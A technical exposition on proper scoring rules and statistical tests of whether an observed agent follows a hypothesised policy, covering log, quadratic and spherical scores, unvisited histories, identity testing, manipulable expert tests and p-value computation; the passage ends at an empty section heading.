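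$$S(p, a) = G(p) + G'_a(p) - \sum_b p_b\, G'_b(p)$$

for some strictly convex function $G$. Here $G'_a(p)$ is the slope of $G$ in the direction of $p_a$. (Where $G$ has a corner, any slope that keeps the tangent below the graph will do.) If "strictly convex" is weakened to "convex", the theorem describes the scores that are proper but not necessarily strictly so. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version for finitely many outcomes and extended the result to outcomes of any kind.

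When there are two actions, we can show the theorem on a graph. Let $x$ be the probability of the first action. For the quadratic score, $G(x) = x^2 + (1-x)^2$, a curve that falls from 1 at $x = 0$ to 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then rises back to 1 at $x = 1$. Each hypothesis corresponds to the tangent at its own value of $x$, and its expected score is the height of that tangent at the true probability. For the hypothesis of 0.8, the curve has height 0.68 and slope 1.2. At the true probability of 0.7, this tangent has height 0.68 − 0.12 = 0.56, as in the table, while the curve has height 0.58. A tangent to a strictly convex curve touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else, so only the true hypothesis has an expected score equal to the curve's height at the true probability.

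The same picture shows why the amended count of hits is not perfect. Its $G$ is the largest of the action probabilities. With two actions, the graph of $G$ is a V with its corner at 0.5. All hypotheses on the same arm of the V share one tangent, the arm itself, so they all get the same score.

The count of hits also lies at one end of a family of strictly proper scores. Good's pseudospherical scores replace the squares in the spherical score with a power $\alpha$ greater than 1:

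$$\frac{p_a^{\alpha - 1}}{\left( \sum_b p_b^\alpha \right)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the spherical score. As $\alpha$ falls towards 1, the scores approach the log score after suitable rescaling. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, they approach the amended count of hits, including its rule for sharing a hit between tied actions. Every score with a finite $\alpha$ singles out the true probabilities, but the amended count does not.

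### From one prediction to a whole record

To score a record of $t$ steps, an observer averages the scores of the separate predictions:

$$z(\mathbf{a}, \pi^*) = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} S\big(\pi^*(H^\tau), a^\tau\big).$$

Lindgren proves that such an average remains proper. It is also strictly proper if the individual scores are. A hypothesis's expected shortfall is never negative at any step, so the average shortfall is zero only if the shortfall is zero at every step. A hypothesis can therefore match the true policy's expected score only by giving the true probabilities at every history in the record. This is what Albrecht and Ramamoorthy meant by "perfect", so perfect scores exist for any finite set of actions.

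The averaged log score, unlike $z_3$, can distinguish the two models of the cycling rock-paper-scissors player. The even mix scores −1.10 in every round. The right model scores 0 in every round after the first, because it gives the move the player makes a probability of 1. Under the quadratic score, the even mix scores 0.33 and the right model scores 1 in those rounds.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's definition holds the histories fixed. Before play begins, however, nobody knows which histories will arise, and the agent's own actions help to determine them. A theorem in Waghmare and Ziegel covers this case. It concerns a random circumstance, a random outcome, and a rule that predicts the outcome's probabilities from the circumstance. For an observer of an agent, the circumstance is the history $H$, the outcome is the next action $a$, and the rule is the hypothesised policy. With higher scores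 better, the theorem states that $S$ is strictly proper if and only if, in every such situation,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ S(\pi^*(H), a) \big] \text{ is highest exactly when } \pi^*(H) = \pi(H) \text{ almost surely.}$$

"Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the histories. If there are finitely many histories, the hypothesis must be right at every history that has positive probability. It can be wrong at histories that never occur, and no score of the observed actions can detect those errors. If the signals are continuous quantities, such as exact temperatures, every individual history may have probability zero. The hypothesis can then be wrong at some histories that could occur, as long as those histories together have probability zero.

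The proof relies on the expected score being an average, over all histories, of the expected score at each one. Strict propriety makes the true probabilities the best choice at each history, and therefore on average. Conversely, if the circumstance never varies, the statement reduces to the definition of a strictly proper score.

An observer can apply the theorem to each step and add up the results, even if the steps are not independent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. The "only if" half implies that a score that uses the same rule at every step and averages the results can single out the true policy in every situation only if that rule is strictly proper. The theorem does not cover scores that pool the actions before comparing them with the hypothesis, as $z_3$ does.

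### Choosing between them

If the true policy is among the hypotheses and the record is long enough, any strictly proper score will rank it first. The choice of score matters when the record is short or when every hypothesis is wrong.

In the table of expected scores, the hypotheses of 0.8 and 0.6 are both wrong by 0.1. The log score ranks 0.6 above 0.8, the spherical score ranks 0.8 above 0.6, and the quadratic score ties them. These are expected values, so more data will not settle the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. They see no way to avoid this and advise choosing a score that suits the application.

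The most important practical difference between the log and quadratic scores is how they treat actions that a hypothesis rules out. If the agent takes such an action even once, the log score is minus infinity, and no later success can raise the average. This is logically sound, since the action refutes the hypothesis, but it means the log score can't distinguish a hypothesis that is nearly right from one that is badly wrong. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (D'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 100 people, of whom 1 chooses the first of three actions, 19 choose the second and 80 choose the third. One model predicts proportions of 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and another predicts that everyone will choose the second action. Both have a log score of minus infinity because of the one person who chose the first action, while their quadratic scores are 0.68 and −0.62.

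Some researchers avoid the problem by adding a small probability of error to such models. As d'Eon and colleagues object, this introduces an important new parameter and no longer evaluates the original model. How much the parameter matters can be seen with a bot that makes the next move in the rock-paper-scissors cycle 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two moves 5 per cent of the time. Three hypotheses all have the cycle right but allow for different rates of slips, split evenly between the other two moves:

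| Hypothesis | Expected log score | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Slips in 1 round in 10 (true) | −0.39 | 0.815 |
| Slips in 1 round in 100 | −0.54 | 0.803 |
| Slips in 1 round in 100,000 | −1.22 | 0.800 |
| Even mix | −1.10 | 0.333 |

The log score ranks the hypothesis that allows for hardly any slips below the even mix, which contains no information about the cycle, while the quadratic score ranks that hypothesis far above the mix. An observer who wants to exploit the cycle would do better with the quadratic ranking, but one who relies on the bot never to slip would want the log score, because it heavily penalizes a hypothesis that understates slips.

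Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, discusses a case where the quadratic score's ranking is questionable. An event has a probability of 0.1. One model gives it a probability of 0, and another gives it 0.25. The first has the better expected Brier score, 0.1 against 0.1125 (lower is better), because its forecast is closer to the true probability. Hoessly suggests that people may prefer the second model, since the first rules out something that happens one time in ten. That preference makes sense if the event is a forbidden action. The log score also ranks the second model higher, with an expected score of −0.40 against minus infinity for the first.

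Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that makes this difference precise for two outcomes. It concerns a person who takes a precaution if the probability of trouble exceeds some threshold $c$, which depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is relative to the other. Under some technical conditions, every proper score amounts to a weighted mixture of such decisions with different thresholds. The quadratic score gives all thresholds equal weight, while the log score gives them weights proportional to $1/(c(1-c))$, which is about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5. If an action has a true probability of 0.01 but the hypothesis gives it 0.001, the log score penalizes the error about a sixth as much as mistaking probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for an even mix, and the quadratic score penalizes it about a five-hundredth as much.

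The log score has two other advantages. First, its total over a record is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the whole run, which for the five-row table is ln 0.00048, or −7.64. Ranking policies by log score is therefore the same as ranking them by Bayesian posterior probability, starting from equal priors. Second, the log score uses only the probability of the action taken, so the observer does not need to know how the hypothesis divides the remaining probability among the other actions. D'Eon and colleagues credit McCarthy with proving that no other proper score has this property, except in the trivial case of two actions, where one probability determines the other.

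Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test favours the quadratic and spherical scores, because it requires every score to lie within one fixed interval. They use this bound to show that the fluctuations of their test statistic eventually follow a normal distribution. The quadratic score always lies between −1 and 1 and the spherical score between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the quadratic score and halving the result puts it on the same scale as $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ without affecting strict propriety. The log score meets the requirement only if the hypothesis never gives any action less than some minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.01, for example, it lies between −4.61 and 0. (Strict propriety does not guarantee a good rejection test.)

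### Why the truth has no fixed mark

The true policy has the highest expected score of any hypothesis. That score equals $G$ evaluated at the true probabilities, so it depends on how random the policy is.

| True probabilities | Log | Quadratic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | −0.611 | 0.58 | 0.762 |
| Two actions equally likely | −0.693 | 0.50 | 0.707 |
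| Three actions equally likely | −1.099 | 0.33 | 0.577 |

A raw score therefore can't be read as a percentage of match. If an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, a hypothesis that states those exact probabilities earns an average quadratic score of 0.58. A hypothesis of 0.54 and 0.46 also earns 0.58 against an agent that always takes the first action, even though the hypothesis is close to an even split and the agent's choice is certain.

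Hoessly shows the problem with simulated patients, whose true risks came from models fitted to an American health survey. Predictions of osteoporosis that were 0.1 too high for every patient had a median Brier score of 0.064, while exactly correct predictions of smoking had a worse median of 0.168. Smoking was harder to predict, even for someone who knew every patient's true risk, because 26 per cent of people in the survey smoked, while only 7 per cent had osteoporosis. Comparing only groups in which the outcome is equally common does not solve the problem. In two other simulations the outcome occurred half the time on average, but in one the individual risks were clustered more tightly around one half. Correct predictions for that group had a median score of 0.200, which was worse than the 0.179 for predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 in the other group.

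A score can even improve as the match gets worse. In another example from d'Eon and colleagues, a model predicts that 60 per cent of people will defect in a game and 40 per cent will cooperate. Its quadratic score is 0.52 in an experiment where exactly 6 of 10 people defect, but rises to 0.64 in one where 9 of 10 defect. D'Eon and colleagues prove that every score that averages separate marks for each observation has this fault.

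One recommended alternative is to measure the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, which is zero for an exact match. This works when many people face the same situation, as in a laboratory experiment. But an observer of a single agent usually sees only one action after each history, so the observed frequencies are 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, and the squared distance equals the Brier score.

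Another remedy is to rescale the score. Weather forecasters use *skill scores*, which are 0 for a reference forecast and 1 for an ideal one. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. This can happen when the reference forecast's score depends on the outcomes, because the scale then changes with them. An observer can avoid this by using the uniform policy as the reference. For a fixed number of actions, the uniform policy gets the same score whatever the agent does, so rescaling preserves strict propriety. But the rescaled score is not a percentage of match either. When the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the true policy has an expected skill of 12 per cent under the log score, 16 per cent under the quadratic score and 19 per cent under the spherical score.

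Exponentiating the log score is no better. The result lies between 0 and 1, but after one step it is the stated probability of the action taken, and scoring by that probability rewards exaggeration.

An observer can interpret only the difference between two hypotheses' scores on the same actions. The agent's randomness affects both expected scores equally, so subtracting them leaves only the difference between their shortfalls. Lindgren recommends calculating this difference for each observation and using the spread of the differences to judge how uncertain their average is. The result shows which hypothesis is closer to the truth, by the chosen score's measure of distance, but not how close either is.

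An observer with only one hypothesis can use its probabilities to calculate the score to expect if it is true. For the five-row table, the expected log score ranges from −0.67 at step 4, where one action has probability zero, to −1.05 at step 5, where the probabilities are nearly even. The average over the five steps is −0.89, compared with −1.53 for agent 2's actions. For the quadratic score, the corresponding figures are 0.45 and 0.07.

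## What no score can establish from the actions observed

An averaged strictly proper score identifies the true action probabilities only at the histories that occurred, while a policy also specifies them at every other history. In 2016, Albrecht and colleagues left open whether perfect scores exist in general, but none exists for whole policies.

The proof is short. Suppose two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, give the same probabilities at every history in the record and differ only after some other history. A score function, which takes only the observed actions and the hypothesised probabilities at each step, then receives the same inputs for both, so

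$$z(\mathbf{a}, \pi_1) = z(\mathbf{a}, \pi_2) \quad \text{for every possible } \mathbf{a}.$$

If $\pi_1$ is the true policy, $\pi_2$ has the same expected score, so $\pi_1$ cannot be the only policy that reaches the maximum. A policy like $\pi_2$ always exists. For example, when two agents have two actions each, their first ten rounds can go in $4^{10}$ ways, or about a million, and a record contains only one of them. Changing what $\pi_1$ does after any of the others produces another such policy.

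In a repeated game, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or betray. An observer hypothesises that the agent always cooperates, but the agent actually cooperates only until the other player betrays it, and then betrays in every later round. If neither player ever betrays, both policies give every observed action a probability of 1. After a thousand rounds, both have an average log score of 0 and an average quadratic score of 1, the highest possible. The retaliating policy is an *undetected departure*, a true policy that differs from the hypothesised one but has the same expected score. Bayesian reasoning doesn't distinguish them either, because each round multiplies both prior probabilities by 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. An observer who is thinking of betraying the agent still needs to know which policy it follows.

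Two policies may also differ only in a history the agent has not reached yet. A policy of cooperating for a thousand rounds and betraying in the next one gets the same score as "always cooperate" throughout those thousand rounds.

### Assumptions that remove the tie

An observer can remove the tie by considering fewer policies. An averaged strictly proper score has a unique best policy if every other policy under consideration differs from the true one in at least one history in the record.

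If the observer assumes that the agent draws every action from one fixed mix, any record meets this condition, because the probabilities at one history determine all the others. If the agent's choice depends only on the previous round of a two-action game, its policy consists of five sets of probabilities, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A record then meets the condition if it includes all five situations. The peaceful record above includes only the opening and mutual cooperation, so the tie remains.

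*Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) gives an example of two different Markov chains (processes whose next state depends only on the current state) that an observer may be unable to tell apart, however much data they collect. Each chain has seven states, and the two differ only in how they move among the first four. Neither chain can cross between those four states and the other three, so a process that starts in one of the other three never reaches the part where the chains differ. The paper therefore uses a measure of difference that is zero for such pairs.

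The observed actions cannot fully justify the assumptions that remove a tie. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, points out that one cannot test a hypothesis against "anything else", because "anything else" includes a process that was certain to produce exactly the data observed. In the five-row table, for example, agent 2 took actions 2, 1, 3, 3 and 2. A policy scripted to take those actions has a total log score of 0, while the hypothesis has −7.64. Anyone can write such a script after the fact, so if every conceivable rival were allowed, any policy that randomises, even the true one, would score lower than some rival.

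### Experiments with adaptive agents

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy encountered unvisited histories in their experiments. They first applied their test to policies that ignored the other agent's actions, and every aspect of those policies eventually became visible. They then applied it to policies that adapt, in 78 two-player games where each player had two actions. Computer programs generated three classes of policy for each game: decision trees, which are deterministic; neural networks, which randomise; and "leader-follower-trigger" agents, which include both deterministic and randomised behaviour.

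Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 10 processes of 10,000 steps for each class in each game, or 780 processes per class. Both players' policies came from the same class. The hypothesis was the true policy in half the processes and a different policy, drawn at random from that class, in the other half. They measured accuracy as the percentage of steps at which the test was correct.

The test was generally accurate when the hypothesis was true, but its accuracy on false hypotheses was mixed. It made virtually no difference whether Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used the scores $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ singly or in any combination, or whether they simulated 10, 50 or 100 action sequences to learn which scores to expect. They concluded that the imperfect scores were only part of the problem, because the test also relies on whatever evidence the observing player's actions happen to produce and does not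 probe the hypothesis.

The decision trees show this most clearly. Each node of a tree corresponds to a past action of the other player, so that player's choices determine which branches are used. One wrong prediction refutes a deterministic hypothesis, so a false tree can remain unrefuted for 10,000 steps only if it predicts every action correctly. This can easily happen when both players are deterministic. If each looks back at most three rounds, for example, there are only $4^3 = 64$ recent histories to react to, so play must start repeating within about 70 rounds, and the remaining steps add no new histories.

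Albrecht and Ramamoorthy repeated the experiments with an observing player that acted at random. Accuracy on false hypotheses improved significantly, especially for decision trees. The test and scores were unchanged, so the improvement came from the evidence in the new records. Accuracy for neural networks stayed relatively low. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that random actions may not probe these policies well enough, and that two different networks can have almost identical action probabilities.

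### How far random probing reaches

Suppose random play reaches a branch of a policy with probability $r$ on each independent trial. The probability of missing that branch in all $m$ trials is $(1-r)^m$, which is at most $e^{-rm}$. This bound falls to 5 per cent when $m = \ln 20 / r$, so the observer needs about $3/r$ trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the branch.

If the branch opens only after the observer makes a particular series of moves, the number of trials grows quickly with the length of that series. With two actions, each extra move halves $r$.

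| Moves needed to open the branch | Probability per trial | Trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 95 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 3,067 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

Each trial here is a separate series of moves. Overlapping series give the observer more chances per round, but a particular series of 20 moves still has less than a 1 per cent chance of appearing anywhere in 10,000 random rounds.

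Each visit to a branch reveals only one action, so if the agent randomises there, the observer must return many times. With the quadratic score, it takes about 84 observations to distinguish probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 from an even mix. If the branch can be reached only by one particular series of ten moves, collecting those observations takes about 86,000 random rounds on average.

Some branches can't be tried again once a player has left them. A random player betrays the retaliating agent within two rounds on average, and the agent never cooperates again. If the hypothesis is wrong only about what the agent does after ten rounds of mutual cooperation, a player who kept cooperating would expose the error, but a random player has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting that far, however long the game continues.

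Deliberate probing can be much more efficient. The observer looks for a history at which the hypothesis and a plausible rival disagree, then tries to bring it about. A single betrayal distinguishes "always cooperate" from the retaliating policy, though if the agent retaliates, the observer loses its cooperation for good. Carmel and Markovitch (1999) promoted active exploration, but Albrecht and Ramamoorthy object that their approach requires heavy computation and restricts hypotheses to simple structures such as deterministic finite-state machines. In the 2016 talk, Albrecht listed how and when to explore a hypothesis as an open question. Probing also reaches only the histories that the observer can bring about. For example, a trader usually cannot cause a market crash to see how a rival's program would respond.

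### Information that only the agent has

Policies can also tie when an agent acts on something the observer never sees. Suppose a trader receives a private tip each day, buys if it is good and sells if it is bad. Tips are good half the time and unrelated to anything public. To the observer, buying and selling each have a probability of one half after every history. The same is true if the trader does the opposite of every tip, or ignores the tips and tosses a coin. A strictly proper score correctly favours the even mix as a description of all three cases, but it cannot show whether or how the trader uses the tips. If the tips later become public, the observer can add them to the history and score the policies again.

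Albrecht and Ramamoorthy exclude this kind of private information, but they say including it would be an important extension, especially for robots, whose observations are often random.

If a private event happens only once, the actions cannot establish its probability, even if the observer can infer its outcome from them. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before the first round and then takes either the first action forever or the second action forever. The hypothesis says the coin is fair, but it actually favours the first action with probability 0.9. After the first round, both the hypothesis and the true policy give every action a probability of 1, so the hypothesis's expected shortfall in total log score is 0.37 whether the record has one round or a million. A strictly proper score ranks the true policy first in expectation, but the observer sees the result of only one toss.

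### Policies that are nearly the same

Small differences between the hypothesized and true action probabilities take many steps to detect, even when they are present at every step. Suppose a hypothesis gives two actions equal probability and the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49. After 10,000 steps, the length of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's simulations, the 0.01 difference from the hypothesis equals two standard errors of the observed frequency. A difference of 0.001 takes a million steps to reach two standard errors.

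Computer scientists study the general problem under the name *identity testing*. The task is to decide whether data come from a known distribution or from one at least a distance $\varepsilon$ away. The usual distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of outcomes. For independent observations with $n$ possible outcomes, *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) proves that the number required to keep the probability of error below $\delta$ is, up to a constant factor,

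$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left( \sqrt{n \log(1/\delta)} + \log(1/\delta) \right).$$

Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of observations needed. For a fixed distance $\delta$, the number grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. For example, a uniform distribution over a million outcomes and one over a random half of them produce observations that look the same until an outcome repeats. Repeats become likely only after about a thousand observations, the square root of a million. *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (2009) cites this pair as a standard example of why a tester needs that many.

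The problem is harder when an observer can draw actions from the hypothesised policy but cannot read its probabilities. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) shows that comparing two unknown distributions takes the larger of $n^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3}$ and $\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2$ observations from each, again up to a constant factor.

These figures assume that the observer can sample the same distribution repeatedly. With a Markov chain, the observer has to wait for the process to return to each state. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, analyse a test that uses one long sequence from an unknown chain. It first checks that the sequence visits every state roughly as often as the known chain would. It then applies a test for independent observations to the moves made from each state. Up to logarithmic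 factors, the required length is

$$\frac{1}{\pi_\star} \max\left( \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon^2}, \; t_{\text{mix}} \right),$$

where $d$ is the number of states, $\pi_\star$ is the fraction of time that the known chain spends in its rarest state, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the time it takes to forget its starting point. The distance $\varepsilon$ refers to the state where the two chains differ most. With ten states, a rarest state that occurs 1 per cent of the time and a distance of 0.1, the first term comes to about 32,000 steps before constants and logarithms. Wolfer and Kontorovich also show that some chains require a length of at least $\sqrt{d}/(\pi_\star \varepsilon^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. As with random probing, the rarest situation sets the cost.

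The test for Markov chains makes no assumptions about how the unknown chain behaves, because a chain that avoids some states fails the first check. An observer of an agent has no such check, because a hypothesised policy predicts only the agent's own actions, while a known Markov chain predicts how often each state will occur. The histories also depend on signals and on other agents, so the absence of betrayals is no evidence against a policy of retaliating.

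Under weaker assumptions, there may be no finite sample size that suffices. *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes* (Ryabko, 2009) assumes only that the process is *stationary* (its probabilities do not depend on the date) and *ergodic* (the frequency of every finite pattern settles to a constant). Under these assumptions, there is a test of any single known process that keeps the probability of a false rejection below a chosen level at every sample size. If the hypothesis is false, the test almost surely accepts it only finitely many times as the data accumulate.

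However, nobody can say in advance how much data will be enough. Ryabko proves this with a process that switches between the hypothesised process and another one, following the hypothesised process for, say, a tenth of the time. For any fixed record length, one can make the switches so rare that each stretch lasts far longer than the observer's record. About one record in ten then falls entirely within a stretch that follows the hypothesised process, and looks exactly as the hypothesis predicts.

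Albrecht and Ramamoorthy consider stationarity and ergodicity unlikely in interactions between agents, and say the existing tests take a lot of resources. For example, an agent that is still learning is not stationary, so even these limited guarantees do not apply to it.

### When an interested party supplies the hypothesis

The hypothesis may come from someone who benefits if it passes, such as the agent's owner or a paid expert. Research on forecasting shows that a person who knows nothing about the agent may be able to pass the observer's test.

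Much of this research began with *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a probability near 0.3 happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. This is a weak requirement, since even the even mix meets it against the cycling rock-paper-scissors player: it forecasts each move with probability one third, and each move occurs in a third of the rounds.

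Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge can become calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes by suitably randomizing the forecasts, as Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) recount in *A nonmanipulable test*. The randomness is essential because any fixed forecasting rule fails if it rains exactly when the rule gives rain a probability below one half. Randomizing avoids this failure when the outcomes do not depend on the forecaster's random choices.

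Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result to any test that is unlikely to reject the true probabilities. He treated the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the outcomes. Suppose the test accepts the true probabilities at least 95 per cent of the time. If the opponent first revealed the probability of choosing each sequence, the forecaster could announce those probabilities and pass at least 95 per cent of the time. A minimax theorem then implies that a forecaster who does not know them can still pass with essentially the same probability on every sequence, by choosing forecasts at random in a suitable way.

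A penalty for failing may not deter a forecaster who knows nothing but can usually pass the test. Suppose the forecaster receives a fee for supplying a theory and pays back twice the fee if the test rejects it. A forecaster who passes 95 per cent of the time still keeps 90 per cent of the fee on average.

Despite these theorems, it is still useful to test a policy that someone fixed in advance for reasons unrelated to the test. The theorems guarantee success for a random choice of policy tailored to the test, but not for any particular policy. If an observer writes down "always cooperate" in advance, a single betrayal by the agent refutes that hypothesis. For such a policy, the theorems don't reduce the test's power to detect departures at the histories that occur.

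Asking an interested party to commit to a complete policy in advance does not stop an ignorant one from passing a test. In Olszewski and Sandroni's analysis, an ignorant expert draws a complete policy at random and commits to it. The expert can then pass any test that uses only the forecasts made along the sequence that occurred, provided that the test rarely rejects the truth, whatever it is. Tests based on the scores described so far use only those forecasts, because a score function ignores the policy's probabilities at unvisited histories.

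A complete policy does, however, make stricter tests possible. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that there are tests an ignorant expert cannot pass, but they must use predictions contingent on data not yet observed. A complete policy includes these predictions, which someone who announces one forecast at a time never states.

Olszewski and Sandroni's 2009 test starts from a fixed list of infinite sequences. Roughly, it rejects a theory if the data follow listed sequences for so long before departing from them that the theory gave such near-matches a negligible probability. Calculating that probability requires the theory's predictions for continuations that never occur. The test accepts the true theory with probability 1, and for every random way of choosing a theory, there are sequences on which it rejects the chosen theory.

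This protection is limited because, as Olszewski and Sandroni note, an ignorant expert facing any finite list of possible true processes can choose a theory at random so that it is likely to pass under every process on the list. Restricting the possible processes helps in some cases. In *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya (2013) assume that the order of the outcomes does not affect their probability, and they construct a test that an ignorant expert cannot manipulate even though it uses only the forecasts made along the way. But this test needs unlimited data, and with finite data the impossibility result applies again. An observer with a short record is therefore safer with a hypothesis from someone who has no stake in the result or who fixed it before knowing how the observer would test it.

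## Turning a score into a decision to reject

Agent 2's actions in the five-row table have an average log score of −1.53, whereas a true follower of the hypothesised policy would average −0.89. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy run the hypothesised policy many times to find out how often a true follower would score that low by chance.

### The algorithm for one score

1. **Draw actions.** At each step, the algorithm takes the history that really occurred and draws an action from the probabilities that the hypothesis gives there. The draws from all the steps form one simulated run. The algorithm makes $N$ such runs, plus one more as a reference.
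2. **Score them.** It scores the observed actions and the simulated runs against the same hypothesis. Each run gets a new score after every step, based on all its actions so far, and the algorithm averages these running scores. It then subtracts the reference run's average.
3. **Fit a curve.** It fits a skew-normal curve to the $N$ simulated differences. This is a bell curve with an extra parameter that allows it to lean to one side.
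4. **Decide.** It divides the height of the curve at the observed difference by the height at the peak. It treats this ratio as a p-value and rejects the hypothesis if the ratio is below the significance level.

In symbols, if $\mathbf{a}^\tau$ is the first $\tau$ actions of a run and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the reference run, then

$$T(\mathbf{a}, \hat{\mathbf{a}}) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \big[ z(\mathbf{a}^\tau, \pi^*) - z(\hat{\mathbf{a}}^\tau, \pi^*) \big], \qquad p \approx \frac{f\big(T(\mathbf{a}, \hat{\mathbf{a}})\big)}{f(\mu)},$$

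where $f$ is the fitted curve and $\mu$ is the location of its peak. The reference run makes no difference to the result, because it shifts the observed value and all the simulated values by the same amount.

For the five-row table, the running $z_1$ scores are 0.167, 0.283, 0.284, 0.463 and 0.470. Their average is 0.334, compared with an expected average of 0.780 if the hypothesis is true. Only 162 runs of actions are possible under the five rows, so we can add up their probabilities instead of simulating. The probability of an average of 0.334 or less is 0.0043, whereas the count of hits gave a p-value of 0.0544 for the same actions. At a level of 0.01, the observer therefore rejects the hypothesis using $z_1$ but not using the count of hits.

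### How many simulations it needs

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy measured how the number of runs, $N$, affects accuracy for policies that follow a preset list of random probabilities and ignore the other agent. They simulated 1,000 processes of 10,000 steps for each setting, with 2, 10 or 20 actions. With $N = 50$, accuracy was often close to 100 per cent when they used $z_1$ or $z_2$. Even with $N = 10$, it averaged about 90 per cent. Raising $N$ from 10 to 50 improved accuracy by up to 10 per cent, and raising it from 50 to 100 made little or no difference.

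They found it remarkable that 50 runs were enough with 20 actions, since there are $20^t$ possible runs of length $t$. But the algorithm only has to estimate the distribution of a single number, and the curve it fits has three parameters no matter how many runs are possible.

With three scores, 20 actions and $N = 100$, one update took less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor, or less than 10 milliseconds when it included fitting the curve. The algorithm refits the curve less and less often as the record grows, about 200 times in 10,000 steps.

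Accuracy is a percentage of time steps, so a test that rejects a false hypothesis at every step from step 500 on is 95 per cent accurate over 10,000 steps. The accuracy figures show that the test works on long records, but not how many actions it needs. They also don't show how many true hypotheses the test rejects at some point, which matters for an observer who checks after every action.

### A ratio of heights is not a p-value

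A p-value is a probability, given by an area under the curve. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy instead use a ratio of heights, because the area is awkward to compute for a skew-normal curve and because it is unclear what "as extreme" means when the curve is lopsided. This ratio can differ considerably from the p-value.

A normal curve's height at $x$ standard deviations from the peak is $e^{-x^2/2}$ times its peak height, so the ratio of the two heights falls below $\alpha$ when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}$.

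| Stated level | Standard deviations needed to reject | True probability of a false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 3.03 | 0.0024 |

The test's true level is thus about a quarter of its stated level of 0.01. This makes the test less likely to reject a true hypothesis but reduces its power. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small steady departure, it needs about 29 per cent more steps than a test whose true level is 0.01. Assuming a normal curve, the observer can correct for this by rejecting when the ratio is below 0.036 for a true level of 0.01, or below 0.147 for a true level of 0.05.

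The difference can change whether the algorithm rejects the hypothesis. In the five-row table, the exact probability of a $z_1$ average as low as agent 2's is 0.0043, which is below a level of 0.01. A normal curve with the correct mean and standard deviation gives a ratio of 0.022, so the algorithm would keep the hypothesis at that level.

The fitted curve can also err in the other direction when $N$ is small. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show an example with $N = 10$ in which the curve was "maximally skewed". This curve is half of a bell, with a vertical edge at the lowest or highest simulated value and a height of zero beyond it. An observed value just beyond the edge has a ratio of zero, so the test rejects the hypothesis at any level. Yet a true follower scores below the lowest of ten simulated runs about one time in eleven. *Flexible modelling in statistics* (2014) describes this as a known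 fault of skew-normal fitting and mentions penalising extreme shapes as a remedy. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest limiting the shape parameter.

### Counting ranks instead

An observer can avoid fitting a curve by counting how many simulated scores are at least as unfavourable as the observed one. If $b$ out of $N$ are, Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation p-values should never be zero*, give the p-value as

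$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}.$$

If the hypothesis is true, the observed score is one more draw from the same distribution as the $N$ simulated scores, so it is equally likely to have any of the $N+1$ ranks. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(N+1)$, so the observer needs at least 99 simulated runs to reach 0.01. To count departures in both directions, the observer can rank the runs by distance from the expected score, which still takes 99 runs, or double the smaller one-sided p-value, which takes 199.

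The more obvious formula, $b/N$, rejects true hypotheses too often because it gives a p-value of zero whenever the observed score is the most extreme. With 50 runs, this happens one time in 51 when the hypothesis is true, so a test at the 0.01 level wrongly rejects about 2 per cent of the time. With ten runs, it wrongly rejects 9 per cent of the time.

With 10 or 50 runs, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test can reject at the 0.01 level only by relying on the shape of the fitted curve beyond most or all of the simulated values. Since their updates take about a millisecond, there is little reason to use so few runs. More runs also make the decision less dependent on chance in the simulation. If the exact p-value is 0.005, a rank test at level 0.01 rejects the hypothesis in 61 per cent of attempts with 99 runs and in 97 per cent with 999.

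### Why the normality proof fails

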